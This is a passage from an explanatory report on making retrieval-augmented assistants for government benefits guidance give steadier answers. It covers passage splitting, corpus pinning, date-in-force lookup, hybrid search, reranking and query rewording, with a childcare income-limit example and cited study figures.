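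To fix this, they have a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, and they put the summary at the start of every passage before embedding it. The summary of this agreement included the name Evelozcity and the agreement's purpose, which was to protect information shared at a meeting. The system then found the right clause. Across the four datasets, adding summaries roughly halved the mismatch and increased the share of the correct text that the search found.

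The researchers also tried different passage lengths with the 150-character summary. The results below are averages over seven values of k.

| Passage length | Passages from the wrong document | Correct text found | Share of retrieved text that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 characters | 20.7% | 23.4% | 10.6% |
| 500 characters | 19.3% | 41.8% | 11.0% |
| 800 characters | 35.0% | 42.9% | 7.8% |

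Lengthening passages from 200 to 500 characters helped a great deal, but lengthening them to 800 found hardly any more of the correct text and brought in many more passages from the wrong documents. This may be because the summary makes up less of a longer passage and so influences its embedding less. Doubling the summary to 300 characters reduced the mismatch for 800-character passages to 29.7%, which fits that explanation.

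In most settings, Reuter and colleagues got better results from generic summaries than from expert-guided ones, though they had expected the reverse. Two legal academics had helped them write instructions for the expert-guided summaries, focusing on details that distinguish agreements, such as the parties, the type of information and the duration. For the Evelozcity question, the expert-guided summary mentioned vehicle prototypes, a five-year term and California law. The system found the right agreement but returned its opening lines, which were useless. The researchers suggest that such detailed summaries may suit only a narrow range of questions, or may contain too much for a small embedding model to combine with the passage. They did not test either explanation.

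### Would summaries work for official guidance?

Reuter and colleagues tested only English contracts and privacy policies, and they point out that legislation has a different structure. They also measured only the search, not the answers. But government guidance shares the feature that caused the trouble, because it repeats almost the same text for different regions, years and benefits. A passage that says "you must earn less than £100,000" could belong to several schemes, so a summary that names the scheme would help to show which one it belongs to.

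The benefit depends on what people include in their questions. The Evelozcity question names the company, so adding the name to each passage creates a match. Someone asking about free childcare hours may not mention that they live in England, and hardly anyone types the tax year, so the details the summary adds match nothing in the question.

Generic summaries are also poor at distinguishing versions of a regulation from different years. The researchers asked for the main entities, the purpose and the key legal topics, but not for dates, so the old and new versions of regulation 15 would probably get nearly the same summary despite their different income limits. A government publisher already knows the title, date and territory of each page, so it could add them to every passage without using a language model.

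The mismatch measure would need care. Another company's confidentiality agreement is always the wrong source, but a regulation and the guidance that explains it may both contain the right answer. The measure can also miss a serious error. Five passages from the Tax-Free Childcare guide that all omit the income limit have a mismatch of zero but could still lead the generator to a wrong answer.

### StrucChunk

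Singh and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method called StrucChunk. It keeps each section whole unless the section exceeds about 768 tokens, and starts it with its position in the law, such as "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6". If the section refers to other provisions, StrucChunk adds a 200-character summary of up to three of them. The researchers paired it with hybrid search, except on the Thai questions, where every method used embeddings alone.

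The table gives the share of questions for which a correct section was in the top five. The comparison figure is the best result with recursive splitting, except for the Thai laws, where it is the best result with fixed-length passages.

| Corpus | Questions | Comparison | StrucChunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Code of Criminal Procedure | 501 | 55.7% | 80.4% |
| Indian Code of Civil Procedure | 501 | 15.8% | 25.9% |
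| GDPR | 501 | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| Thai financial laws (NitiBench) | 3,730 | 59.4% | 85.6% |

Most of the gap in the Thai result comes from a scoring rule, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks, even though other researchers wrote the questions. The fixed-length passages had at most 553 characters, and a section counted as found only if one passage contained all of it. For 1,105 of the questions, the section was too long to fit, so the fixed-length method failed automatically. On the remaining 2,625 questions, it succeeded 84.5% of the time. The rule exaggerates the harm done by fixed-length splitting, because a generator can still use a passage that contains most of a section, but a passage that omits the exception should count as a failure.

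Simply cutting the Thai laws at sections worked as well as StrucChunk, with a success rate of 86.1%. The added summaries raised the success rate from 81.3% to 83.2% when the correct section referred to others, but lowered it from 88.4% to 86.8% when it did not. This fits the trade-off over passage length, since extra text can supply missing context but also blurs the embedding.

Singh and colleagues wrote the Indian and GDPR questions themselves with the help of AI. Some questions name the section they are about, such as one on detention "under Section 167(2)(a)", which makes them easy to match to a passage that begins with its section number. A parent asking about nursery fees won't cite a section number. The success rate on factual questions rose from 41.9% to 72.5% for the Code of Criminal Procedure, but only from 10.2% to 11.4% for the Code of Civil Procedure. A law graduate checked 100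 of the Indian questions, but the paper gives the level of agreement as "X/100", with the number missing, so the quality of the marking is uncertain.

Singh and colleagues also compared the two methods on 776 questions from LegalBench-RAG. The top eight StrucChunk passages contained 48.2% of the correct text, compared with 23.6% for the top eight from recursive splitting. But StrucChunk's passages are longer, so eight of them hold more text. Two StrucChunk passages contained 24.9% of the correct text, and 3.85% of the text they retrieved was correct, the same share as for eight recursive passages. So most of the advantage disappears when the two methods return about the same amount of text. Singh and colleagues argue that a complete provision is more useful than a fragment to the model writing the answer, which is plausible, but they did not test any answers.

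### Why recutting can change an answer

Splitting a corpus differently gives every passage a new embedding and changes how many passages compete for the top k. StrucChunk, for instance, divides the GDPR into 126 passages, while recursive splitting produces 211. If the operator keeps k at five, the generator also receives a different amount of text. The passage stating the income limit might fall from fourth place to sixth and no longer be retrieved, even though the limit is still £100,000 and the parent asked the same question.

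The way a text is cut up can have a large effect on answers. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) compares two simpler methods with an adaptive one that selects how to cut, keeping the search settings and the generator the same. With either of the simpler methods, the system answered 49 of 99 questions and said it didn't know the answers to the rest. With the adaptive method, it answered 65. The adaptive method's correctness score was 78.0%, compared with 70.1% for the weaker of the simpler methods. These totals don't show how many individual answers changed, and some may have become worse.

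NitiBench found that changing from fixed-length passages to whole sections had almost no effect. According to Singh and colleagues, the score for how fully the answers covered the correct ones rose from 86.6 to 86.7 out of 100. Singh and colleagues suggest that the generator compensated for poor passages with what it had learned in training. The design of the test may also explain the result. To compare the methods fairly, NitiBench excluded every question whose section did not fit into a single fixed-length passage, and those are the questions on which cutting would do the most harm.

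A small change in passage length can remove an answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that discards leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer, a common way to tidy an index. With 80-token passages, the system lost the answers to 23 of 500 general-knowledge questions before any search took place, compared with three for 140-token passages. An exception at the end of a section of a regulation could be lost in the same way.

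With fixed-length cutting, even an unrelated edit can have this effect. If an editor adds two words at the start of the childcare rule, every later boundary falls two words earlier in the rule. The first passage then ends at "look after", the second begins "your child, unless", and the final word, "year", is left alone in a third. On a long page, a new sentence in the introduction could separate a rule from its exception several screens further down. Scheduled updates to the corpus can therefore change answers about rules that the editors never touched. Cutting at sections limits the damage to the section that changed. Freezing the text prevents such changes only if the operator also freezes the method of cutting.

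## Why can the same question get different passages on different days?

A parent who types the same question in March and in May may get different passages because the system has changed. The agency may have published or withdrawn pages, or its technical staff may have replaced the embedding model or rebuilt the index. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) tested several of these causes separately. New documents and a different embedding model changed the results most. Numerical rounding had a small effect, and rebuilding an index under controlled conditions had none.

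### New pages push out old ones

If a passage from a new page scores higher than one in the top k, it takes a place there and the lowest-ranked passage drops out. The old passages' scores stay the same, because in embedding search a passage's score depends only on that passage and the question. When the agency withdraws a page, the passages ranked below it move up. Editing a page changes the embeddings of the edited passages and, with fixed-length cutting, can also move the boundaries of later passages on the page.

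Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 questions and recorded the top 50 results for each. They then added about 1,980 documents and ran the same questions again. On average, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the question. The results that remained stayed in the same order.

An average of 80% is about what we would expect if the new documents were as relevant as the old ones, because they made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and would take about a fifth of the places. On the same assumption, a system that keeps five passages would return the same five for only about a third of questions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agency will rarely add that many pages at once, but its new pages will tend to cover a single subject. After a change to childcare support, the new pages could all displace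 older passages in the results for childcare questions, but they would have little effect on the results for questions about fishing licences.

Keyword search can also reorder the old passages, because BM25 gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus. If the agency publishes 50 new pages that mention "adjusted net income", the phrase counts for less in every search. A passage that ranked first because of that phrase could then fall, even though nobody has edited it.

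### A new embedding model

Embeddings from different models are not comparable. The 17th number in one model's list is unrelated to the 17th in another's, so an operator who changes the model normally has to embed the whole corpus again. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to build a second index with the new model, check it, switch users over and retire the old one.

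Switching embedding models can change the results a great deal. Wang and Tallent compared three models on the same 5,000 documents, using an exact search. Any two of them shared between 43% and 54% of their top 50 results. One of the three, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, is a general language model rather than an embedding model, judging by its name, so the 54% for the other two is probably the better guide. That 54% corresponds to a retrieval overlap of only 0.37. Two versions of a model from the same developer may agree more.

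Some methods try to avoid embedding everything again. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, translates each new question embedding into the old model's format and reports finding 95% to 99% as many relevant results as a full rebuild. Zhao and colleagues argue that the translation should be compared with the old model, since the operator could keep using it. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant passages in its top ten and the new one found 88.1%. A translation had to reach 94.7% of the new model's result to match the old one, and the best of the five kinds they tested reached 64%.

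Another method works better but makes the change gradual. The software finds candidate passages with the old index, rescores them with the new model, and embeds the rest of the corpus in the background. In the same upgrade, this method found almost as many relevant passages as the new model alone. But the software also searches the passages it has already embedded with the new model, so the same question can get different passages as the embedding progresses.

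A collection of hundreds of millions of documents can take days to embed, but official guidance is much smaller. Prior and colleagues indexed the German Civil Code by section in 51 seconds. At that speed, a corpus 100 times larger would take less than an hour and a half. An agency therefore has time to rebuild its whole index, which changes the results once, on a date it chooses.

### Approximate search

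The simplest way to find the nearest passages is to compare the question with every passage. This is slow for very large collections, so many systems use an approximate search, most often HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). When the software adds a passage to an HNSW index, it links the passage to some of its nearest neighbours, commonly 16. The bottom layer contains every passage, and each higher layer contains fewer than the one below.

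A search starts in the top layer and repeatedly moves to whichever linked passage is closest to the question. When no link leads any closer, it drops to the layer below. In the bottom layer, it keeps a shortlist of the best passages found so far and follows their links until the shortlist stops improving. This takes far fewer comparisons than an exact search, but the search can miss a close passage if none of the links it follows leads to it.

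The links between passages depend on which ones were already in the index when each new one was added, so the loading order matters. Elliott and Clark (2024), in *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall*, changed only the order and found that the share of true nearest neighbours in the results varied by up to 12.8 percentage points. The largest difference came when they chose the order using a measure of how complex the data is around each item. When they loaded shop products one category at a time, changing the order of the categories made a difference of up to 8 points. An agency that loads all its childcare pages and then all its tax pages is doing something similar, although the study used product images, not legal text. Elliott and Clark, who work for the search company Marqo, used typical default settings. A longer shortlist would find more of the true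 neighbours but make each search slower.

Wang and Tallent built each of their indexes five times from the same stored embeddings, with the random settings fixed, and got identical results every time. This is compatible with the findings on loading order. An approximate index can miss a passage, but it will miss the same passage again if the operator rebuilds it in exactly the same way.

Many assistants for official guidance could avoid the problem by using exact search. With 10,000 passages and 384 numbers per embedding, comparing a question with every passage takes about 3.8 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few milliseconds.

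### Ties, rounding and live web search

If the same sentence appears as a separate passage from two pages, both passages have the same embedding and score. When such a tie falls at the top-k cut-off, the passage the software selects may depend on the order in which it loaded the pages. The problem is older than RAG, and *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018) examines how ties affect the repeatability of experiments with Lucene, a widely used keyword search library. Rounding creates more ties, and *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends calculating the final score at higher precision to remove them. The operator can sort any passages that are still tied by a permanent identifier.

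Ordinary rounding rarely changes which passages are selected unless scores at the cut-off are nearly tied. Wang and Tallent found that using 16 bits per number instead of 32 moved one model's embeddings by about 0.0006. If the question's and the passage's embeddings both have length 1 and move by that much, the passage's score can change by at most about 0.0012. The gap between two passages' scores can then shrink by at most about 0.0024, so a gap of 0.01 at the cut-off keeps the selection the same. With bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, the embeddings moved by about 0.006, which could be enough to close that gap. In practice, few results change. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that on one collection the top ten kept 99.94% of the exact results with the standard 16-bit format and 99.59% with bfloat16.

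An assistant that searches the live web is harder to control, because its operator chooses neither the pages nor how the search engine ranks them. *HoH* (2025) found a nearly 50% chance of outdated information appearing in a search engine's top five results, even when the search took time into account. That figure doesn't measure how much the results changed from day to day. An operator can save the text that a live search returned, but can't expect the same search to return the same results later.

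### How to pin a corpus

A pinned corpus is a dated, identified version of the corpus that changes only through a deliberate release. For a childcare assistant, the procedure could be as follows.

1. The agency chooses authoritative sources, such as the GOV.UK guide, the Childcare Payments Act and the regulations. It leaves out forum posts and superseded guidance. It also decides which text prevails when two official ones differ, as regulation 15 and HMRC's summer press release do for a parent who pays into a pension.

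2. Staff record a version and the dates in force for every provision. Official publishers may already supply these. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions from a government service that gives the start date, end date and status of each, including some that are not yet in force.

3. The operator freezes the text, the passages, the index and the embedding model under one identifier, such as "childcare-2026-11". A model on another company's servers may disappear. Cymbler and colleagues had to replace one language model during their tests because every provider they could use had retired it. Running a downloaded copy of an embedding model avoids that risk.

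4. The system logs the corpus identifier with every answer, together with the identifiers of the passages that the generator received. If a parent complains that the assistant promised them the top-up, staff can check whether those passages included the income limit.

5. Before each release, testers put a fixed set of questions to the old and new versions. They write down beforehand which answers should change, and investigate any other differences. They compare the passages as well as the answers, because the generator's randomness can change an answer by itself.

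6. The agency publishes what changed. "The income limit falls on 6 April" is more useful to the public than "143 passages updated".

Even a good test can miss rare errors. Suppose a release wrongly changes the answers to 1% of the questions people ask. A random sample of 300 questions would include none of the affected questions about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, the release would cause about 1,000 wrong answers a month. Testers should therefore add questions about the rules that have changed, since a random sample may contain very few.

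The identical rebuilds in Wang and Tallent's experiments are good evidence that freezing the embeddings and the index makes a search repeatable. The experiments used general web text and looked only at the search results, so they don't show that the answers would be correct.

### Would a pinned corpus be out of date?

The main objection to pinning is that a pinned corpus may stay out of date and give everyone the same answer from a rule that no longer applies. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated passages made two models, Llama and Qwen, give wrong answers to 30% and 37% of the questions that each could answer correctly without them. When the instructions told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems give the generator a similar instruction, so on some questions an outdated corpus could be worse than none.

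A corpus that updates automatically can be out of date too. Software that copies official websites every night would keep collecting the older Childcare Choices page, with its outdated advice on when to apply, as long as the page stayed online. With a pinned corpus, staff at least know when someone last checked the text. The agency still needs frequent releases and a quick way to make urgent corrections, for example after a court ruling.

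Dates in force also help the generator, provided they include an end date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, adding dates to the evidence helped only modestly, but stating in the prompt when the old evidence stopped applying made the larger models switch to the right answer almost every time. A passage marked "applies until 5 April 2027" is therefore safer than one marked "published 6 April 2026".

### A benefit rate that changes in April

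Suppose a weekly allowance is £80 until 5 April 2027 and £84 from 6 April. The government announces many such changes months ahead, so the agency can include both rates in its January release, with the dates when each applies.

| Asked on | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2027 | How much is the allowance? | £80, rising to £84 on 6 April |
| 20 March 2027 | How much will I get each week in May? | £84 |
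| 10 April 2027 | How much is the allowance? | £84 |
| 10 April 2027 | How much was I due for the last week of March? | £80 |

"How much is the allowance?" should get a different answer in April, even if the wording and the corpus stay the same. Pinning should therefore keep the answer the same for a given question, corpus version and date. Testers who required the same answer on every date would count a correct change as a fault.

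The question about the last week of March needs the old rate even though the person asks it in April. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that which version of a law applies generally depends on when the relevant events happened, with some exceptions where a newer rule covers earlier events.

Similarity scores can't reliably distinguish between the two rates. The passages differ only in an amount and some dates, so their embeddings are almost the same, and a trivial change in wording could change which one ranks first. Old versions can also crowd out other passages. One article of the French tax code, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions, and without a date filter several of them could fill the top five.

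### How retrieval by date in force works

Hudson de Martim of Brazil's Federal Senate has worked out a way to store legislation so that software can look up the text for any date. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) calls the inability to do this "diachronic blindness". His example is a question about whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. An amendment added that right to Article 6 in 2000, so a search that finds only the current version of the article would wrongly suggest that the right existed in 1999.

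*Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) describes a knowledge graph, a set of records joined by labelled links. Article 6 of the constitution has one permanent record and a separate record for each version of its text. Each amendment also has a record, linked to the version it ended and the version it created. To find the text for a given date, the software uses the latest version from on or before that date. Unchanged provisions keep their records, so an amendment doesn't require a new copy of the whole constitution.

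*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes how a language model could use such a graph. Once the software has identified the provision and date to look up, the same graph always returns the same version. The graph can also show what it contained on an earlier date, which matters if the agency later corrects a mistake. Suppose staff discover in June that the January release gave the new allowance as £85 instead of £84. Someone who asked in April was due £84, but the assistant's records showed £85. Staff need both facts to handle a complaint, and they can use the corpus identifier in the log to find which version the assistant used.

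De Martim (2026) argues for the approach but does not compare systems in a test. Cymbler and colleagues did, asking 11 language models 209 questions about French tax rules as they stood on particular dates. Their system first searched for the relevant articles, then looked up the version of each that applied on the given date.

| What the model received | Average share of fully correct answers |
|---|---|
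| No passages | 3.0% |
| The current version of the correct article | 2.7% |
| The versions in force on the relevant date, found by search | 98.3% |

The gap is so large partly because of how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They left out any that a model had answered correctly from its training, and the current text lacked the right figure for all but one of the rest. The questions also stated a date, and 175 of them included the article number. The experiment shows that looking up the version by date works once the system has found the right provision and date, but not that the system would do as well if a parent asked about "help with nursery fees".

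Finding the date is simple if the question states one. The system in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which answers questions about German law, extracts the date with a text pattern and searches only the versions of the law valid on that date. Most people asking about a benefit won't give a date. A system can default to today's date, but if they mention a past payment, it may need to prompt them for the period.

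A strict date filter can also remove the right rule. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation requirements. If the university records only that new requirements replaced the old ones in 2021, a filter for today's rules will hide the ones these students need. Staff therefore have to record whom each version covers as well as when it applies.

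Nam and colleagues use dates to adjust the ranking instead of excluding passages. Their score combines similarity with a measure of how well the dates fit:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × date fit

The date fit falls as the date in the question gets further from the period when the passage applies, and α is larger when the question states a date. This method tolerates missing dates better, but it can still rank a passage with the wrong rate first if the passage's similarity score is high enough. It improved one measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6% on questions and documents written by a language model. It only reorders passages that the first search found, so it can't recover a version that the search missed.

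### What pinning cannot do

Two wordings of a question can still retrieve different passages from a pinned corpus. In the pay-rise example, both parents searched the same corpus with the same embedding model. If the agency had pinned that corpus, everyone who typed the question about nursery fees would have missed the income limit until the next release. Pinning does make the fault easier to study, because testers can try other wordings and know that any change in the passages comes from the wording.

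## Which changes to the search make answers steadier?

When two wordings of a question retrieve different passages, a competent generator can still give the same answer if both sets include the governing provision. The most useful measure of a remedy is therefore how often the generator receives that provision when people ask the same question in different words. Most studies of these remedies instead report accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

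### Hybrid search

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search on the same question and merges the two rankings. Simply adding the scores would not work, because BM25 scores have no fixed maximum and a cosine never exceeds 1. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each passage's position in each ranking. As *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a test of search over Greek statutes, points out, this avoids having to put the scores on a common scale. The fused score of a passage p is

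score(p) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank of p) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank of p)

Singh and colleagues used this formula in StrucChunk. They kept the customary 60 because they had no spare questions for tuning it.

Adding 60 to each rank gives neighbouring places almost the same score. First place scores 1/61 and second place 1/62, which is less than 2% lower. Appearing in both rankings matters much more. A passage ranked 61st in both searches (2/121, or 0.0165) narrowly beats one ranked first in one search and missing from the other (1/61, or 0.0164).

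In the earlier example, a parent asked, "I've had a pay rise, do I still get help with nursery fees?" Embedding search ranked the passage on the income limit fourth, and the system kept only the top three. Keyword search is unlikely to help, because that passage shares no distinctive words with the question. The table shows the fused scores with and without a glossary that adds "adjusted net income" to the keyword search whenever someone writes "pay rise". The keyword ranks are invented, like the earlier scores.

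| Passage | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Fused score | Keyword rank with glossary | Fused score with glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare the scheme can pay for | 1 | 1 | 0.03279 (1st) | 3 | 0.03227 (1st) |
| £2 top-up for every £8 | 2 | 2 | 0.03226 (2nd) | 4 | 0.03175 (4th) |
| Minimum earnings | 3 | 4 | 0.03150 (3rd) | 2 | 0.03200 (3rd) |
| £100,000 income limit | 4 | 5 | 0.03101 (5th) | 1 | 0.03202 (2nd) |
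| Three-monthly renewal | 5 | 3 | 0.03126 (4th) | 5 | 0.03077 (5th) |

Without the glossary, fusion lowers the income limit from fourth place to fifth. With the glossary, the limit comes second and reaches the generator. Fusion can help only if at least one of the searches ranks the governing provision highly.

A test with real questions from the public had a similar result. For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the provisions that officials cited in reply. In a search of 4,467 provisions, BM25 placed 23.4% of the relevant ones in its top ten, while two embedding models placed 48.7% and 53.8%. Merging each embedding search with BM25 lowered these figures to 45.1% and 49.8%. The researchers suggest that BM25's weaker ranking added noise. They measured only accuracy, so the test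 doesn't show whether merging the searches made the results steadier.

*Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* measured the effect of rewording. Its hybrid system merged embedding search with SPLADE, a keyword method that also gives weight to related words. The table shows how much ranking quality changed compared with the original wording.

| New wording | Embedding search | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|
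| Conversational | −11.6% | −7.9% |
| Semi-technical | −9.9% | −13.6% |
| Keyword-heavy | +3.0% | −2.4% |

Fusion ranked results better than embedding search for every wording. It also changed less than embedding search for the conversational and keyword-heavy wordings, but more for the semi-technical one. *DocRetriever* (2026), which covers documents that combine text and images, reports that rephrasing lowered the performance of keyword search by about 8%, and of embedding and hybrid search by about 4% each. In that test, hybrid search was no steadier than embedding search alone.

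Keyword search does better than embedding search when questions contain exact terms. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested business questions of this kind, and BM25, a keyword method, scored 63.9% on paraphrased versions, compared with 51.8% for embedding search. Results can depend on how testers write the questions. *A RAG-Based Institutional Assistant* (2025) attributes part of BM25's lead to questions that were drawn from the source text and shared its vocabulary. When those questions were paraphrased, an embedding model slightly beat BM25 on the shortest passages. Hybrid search, which combines the two methods, is simple to add because it needs only a second index and some arithmetic, but an agency should test it on questions the public has asked.

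### Reranking

An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers before anyone asks a question, so the same list has to serve every question. A reranker is usually a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage as a single text and scores the passage's relevance. It can relate any word in the question to any word in the passage. A good cross-encoder could therefore connect "pay rise" with "income above £100,000" and score the passage on the income limit higher than the one on minimum earnings.

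*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that two passages about rules can cover the same topic while only one legally supports the answer. One remedy it describes is to train the search to prefer passages that imply a statement based on the question. For a parent on £101,000, the statement might be "a parent with this income cannot claim", which follows from the income limit but not from the minimum earnings rule.

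A cross-encoder has to process every candidate after the question arrives, which would be slow for a whole corpus, so a faster search first supplies a shortlist. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, the system retrieves four times as many passages as it needs, reranks them and keeps the best quarter. When it needs five passages, the shortlist has 20.

The governing provision then only has to reach the top 20 in the first search, instead of the top five. Its place within the 20 doesn't matter, because the cross-encoder scores each passage separately. If a rewording moves the income limit from fourth place to 15th, the reranker can put it back, but it never receives a passage that falls to 21st.

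The reranker's scores also depend on how the question is worded, so two parents with the same shortlist can still get different passages. *Out of Style* (2025) reports that, on general questions, reranking improved retrieval by an average of 16.56% for reworded questions and 7.40% for the originals, though some of the loss from rewording remained. The gains could be larger or smaller when searching statutes.

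### Searching with several wordings

A system can also have a language model reword the question, search with each version and merge the results. If a search with one wording misses the income limit, a search with another may find it. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, rewriting helps most when questions and documents are least alike, as they often are for benefits.

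In *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026) tested this at Dell on 115 artificial support questions, each based on a known help article. Their existing system already used hybrid search and a reranker. They added one reworded version of each question, merged the two reranked lists by rank and kept the top ten results. The right article was in the top ten for 50% to 51% of questions before the change, but only 44% to 48% after it, depending on the instruction they gave the rewording model.

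The drop makes sense because the two searches found different passages. Their retrieval overlap averaged 0.28 with the most cautious instruction and about 0.09 with the other two. When two lists of ten share nothing, 20 passages compete for ten places and rank fusion drops roughly the bottom half of each list, so an article that was seventh in the original search can disappear.

Merging put the right article in the top three slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and retrieval took about 21% longer. The researchers did not test whether different people's wordings would lead to the same article, so this is evidence about accuracy, not stability. However, the overlap figures show how much a single rewording can change the results.

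When the researchers reranked the merged list against the reworded question instead of the original, the right article came first for 8% to 16% of questions, down from about 30%. A reranker should therefore use the question as the person worded it.

Merging should help stability most when the results for every wording are merged with those from the same extra search. For example, two parents' questions might retrieve entirely different passages. If the system merges each list equally with the results for one standard question, and those results share no passages with either list, half of each merged list will be the same. The retrieval overlap then rises from 0 to 1/3. However, the extra search helps only if it finds the governing provision.

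*CanLegalRAGBench* includes another method, in which the system drafts an answer and then searches with that draft, because an answer tends to share more words with the documents than the question does. This is risky for eligibility questions. If the draft answer to the parent wrongly states that the help continues, the next search may find more text that seems to support it.

Some systems also let the language model decide whether to search. For *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026), 12 people wrote two rewordings each for a total of 600 general-knowledge questions. In up to 55% of cases, at least one rewording changed whether the model decided to search.

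The models' own search queries also drifted off topic. One question asked which of two films, one of them the Ethiopian film *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. After a person reworded the question slightly, the model's fourth search was for a "korean movie director". On one set of questions, accuracy with embedding search fell from 59.2% for the original wording to 43.4% for the human rewordings. An assistant for official guidance can avoid one of these problems by always searching.

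### A maintained list of questions

An agency could keep a list of standard questions, each linked to the provisions needed to answer it. The system would match an incoming question to the nearest entry and send that entry's provisions to the generator. Staff could list "Do I still get help with nursery fees after a pay rise?" next to the same question in official wording and link both to the income limit. People's questions resemble each other more than they resemble regulations, so matching a question to the list should be easier than searching the law directly.

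Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, built a much larger version at Amazon, with 38 million questions and answers. Their system finds similar questions in the index and gives them to the language model along with the new one. In one test, they skipped the search and supplied five wordings already known to be equivalent. They then measured the average similarity between the embeddings of the model's answers to five further wordings of the same question. Average similarity rose from 53 to 81 out of 100 for Mixtral, and from 81 to 85 for Llama 2, which had the smallest gain.

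The researchers also counted how many of the five answers were correct. The table gives Mixtral's results for 5,518 sets of questions.

| Answers to the five wordings | Question alone | With equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 621 | 1,059 |
| Some correct | 868 | 263 |
| All wrong | 4,029 | 4,196 |

Mixed results became much rarer, and most of the change was towards correct answers. But the number of sets with five wrong answers also rose by 167. The supplied questions contained no new facts, so the model still had to answer from its training. A benefits assistant would also give the model the provisions, which should make wrong answers less common.

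The main risk is a wrong match. Someone asking about "help with nursery fees" might mean Tax-Free Childcare or the 30 funded hours, and matching everyone who uses that phrase to the same entry would give some of them a consistent answer about the wrong scheme. Matching could also discard an important fact. If a parent says they have paid £800 into a pension, the system must pass that detail to the generator instead of replacing the whole question with the standard one. Staff also have to review the linked provisions whenever the rules change, so the list should be part of the pinned corpus.

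### More passages, or the whole document

The simplest change is to increase k. In the pay-rise example, keeping four passages instead of three would have included the income limit. The Korean fire-safety test shows how much a longer list can help. The figures below are for the better of the two embedding models, and the word counts are based on the average length of a provision.

| Provisions retrieved | Approximate words | Relevant provisions found |
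|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 53.8% |
| 20 | 2,100 | 61.7% |
| 50 | 5,200 | 72.8% |

Even a search that returned 50 provisions missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones. The extra text can also distract the generator, and 20 provisions already reach the length at which the small generator in Bennani's test began to give worse answers.

Longer lists of retrieved passages can also make answers less consistent. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland increased the number of passages from five to 15, using a generator they had already trained for consistency. The share of correct answers rose from 59% to 61%, but agreement between answers to different wordings of the same question fell from 59.3% to 56.1%. The researchers suggest the additional passages contained more loosely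 related text, which gave the answers more ways to differ.

Sending whole documents to the generator removes one source of variation. Suppose the system sends the entire Tax-Free Childcare guide whenever the search matches any part of it. All five passages in the pay-rise example come from that guide, so the generator receives the income limit whichever of them the search finds. The wording of the question then affects only which documents the system selects. This is practical for a short guide but not for a long statute, and the generator still has to find the exception among rules about earnings, renewals and approved childcare.

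### Following cross-references

Following the references between provisions could make retrieval steadier, because those references don't depend on how someone words a question. A search that finds one relevant provision could use its references to find others, even if they share no words with the question.

In one of the Korean questions, someone asked whether an open corridor counted towards the floor area used to classify a "windowless floor". The provision that best matched the question defined a windowless floor, but it left the measurement of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. Chae and colleagues built a graph of such references and used it to adjust the ranking. Each provision that the first search finds gives a bonus to the provisions it cites. The bonus is smaller if the citing provision refers to many others, or if many provisions cite the same target, as they might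 a general opening article. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = s + β × B × (1 − s)

where s is the original similarity score, B is the bonus and β sets how much the references count. If β × B is 0.2, a provision with a score of 0.4 gains 0.12, while one with a score of 0.9 gains only 0.02. The adjustment therefore helps provisions that the first search ranked low, without greatly changing the order at the top.

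The adjustment increased the share of relevant provisions in the top ten from 48.7% to 53.3% for one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% for the better one. NitiBench found no clear effect from following references. Both tests measured accuracy, so it is still uncertain how much the links would reduce variation between wordings.

For the childcare rule, the software would have to follow references in both directions. The Childcare Payments Act 2014 leaves the income figure to regulations made later, so it can't cite regulation 15 of the 2015 regulations by number, but those regulations do name the Act. A system that starts from section 10 of the Act must therefore look for later legislation that refers to the Act.

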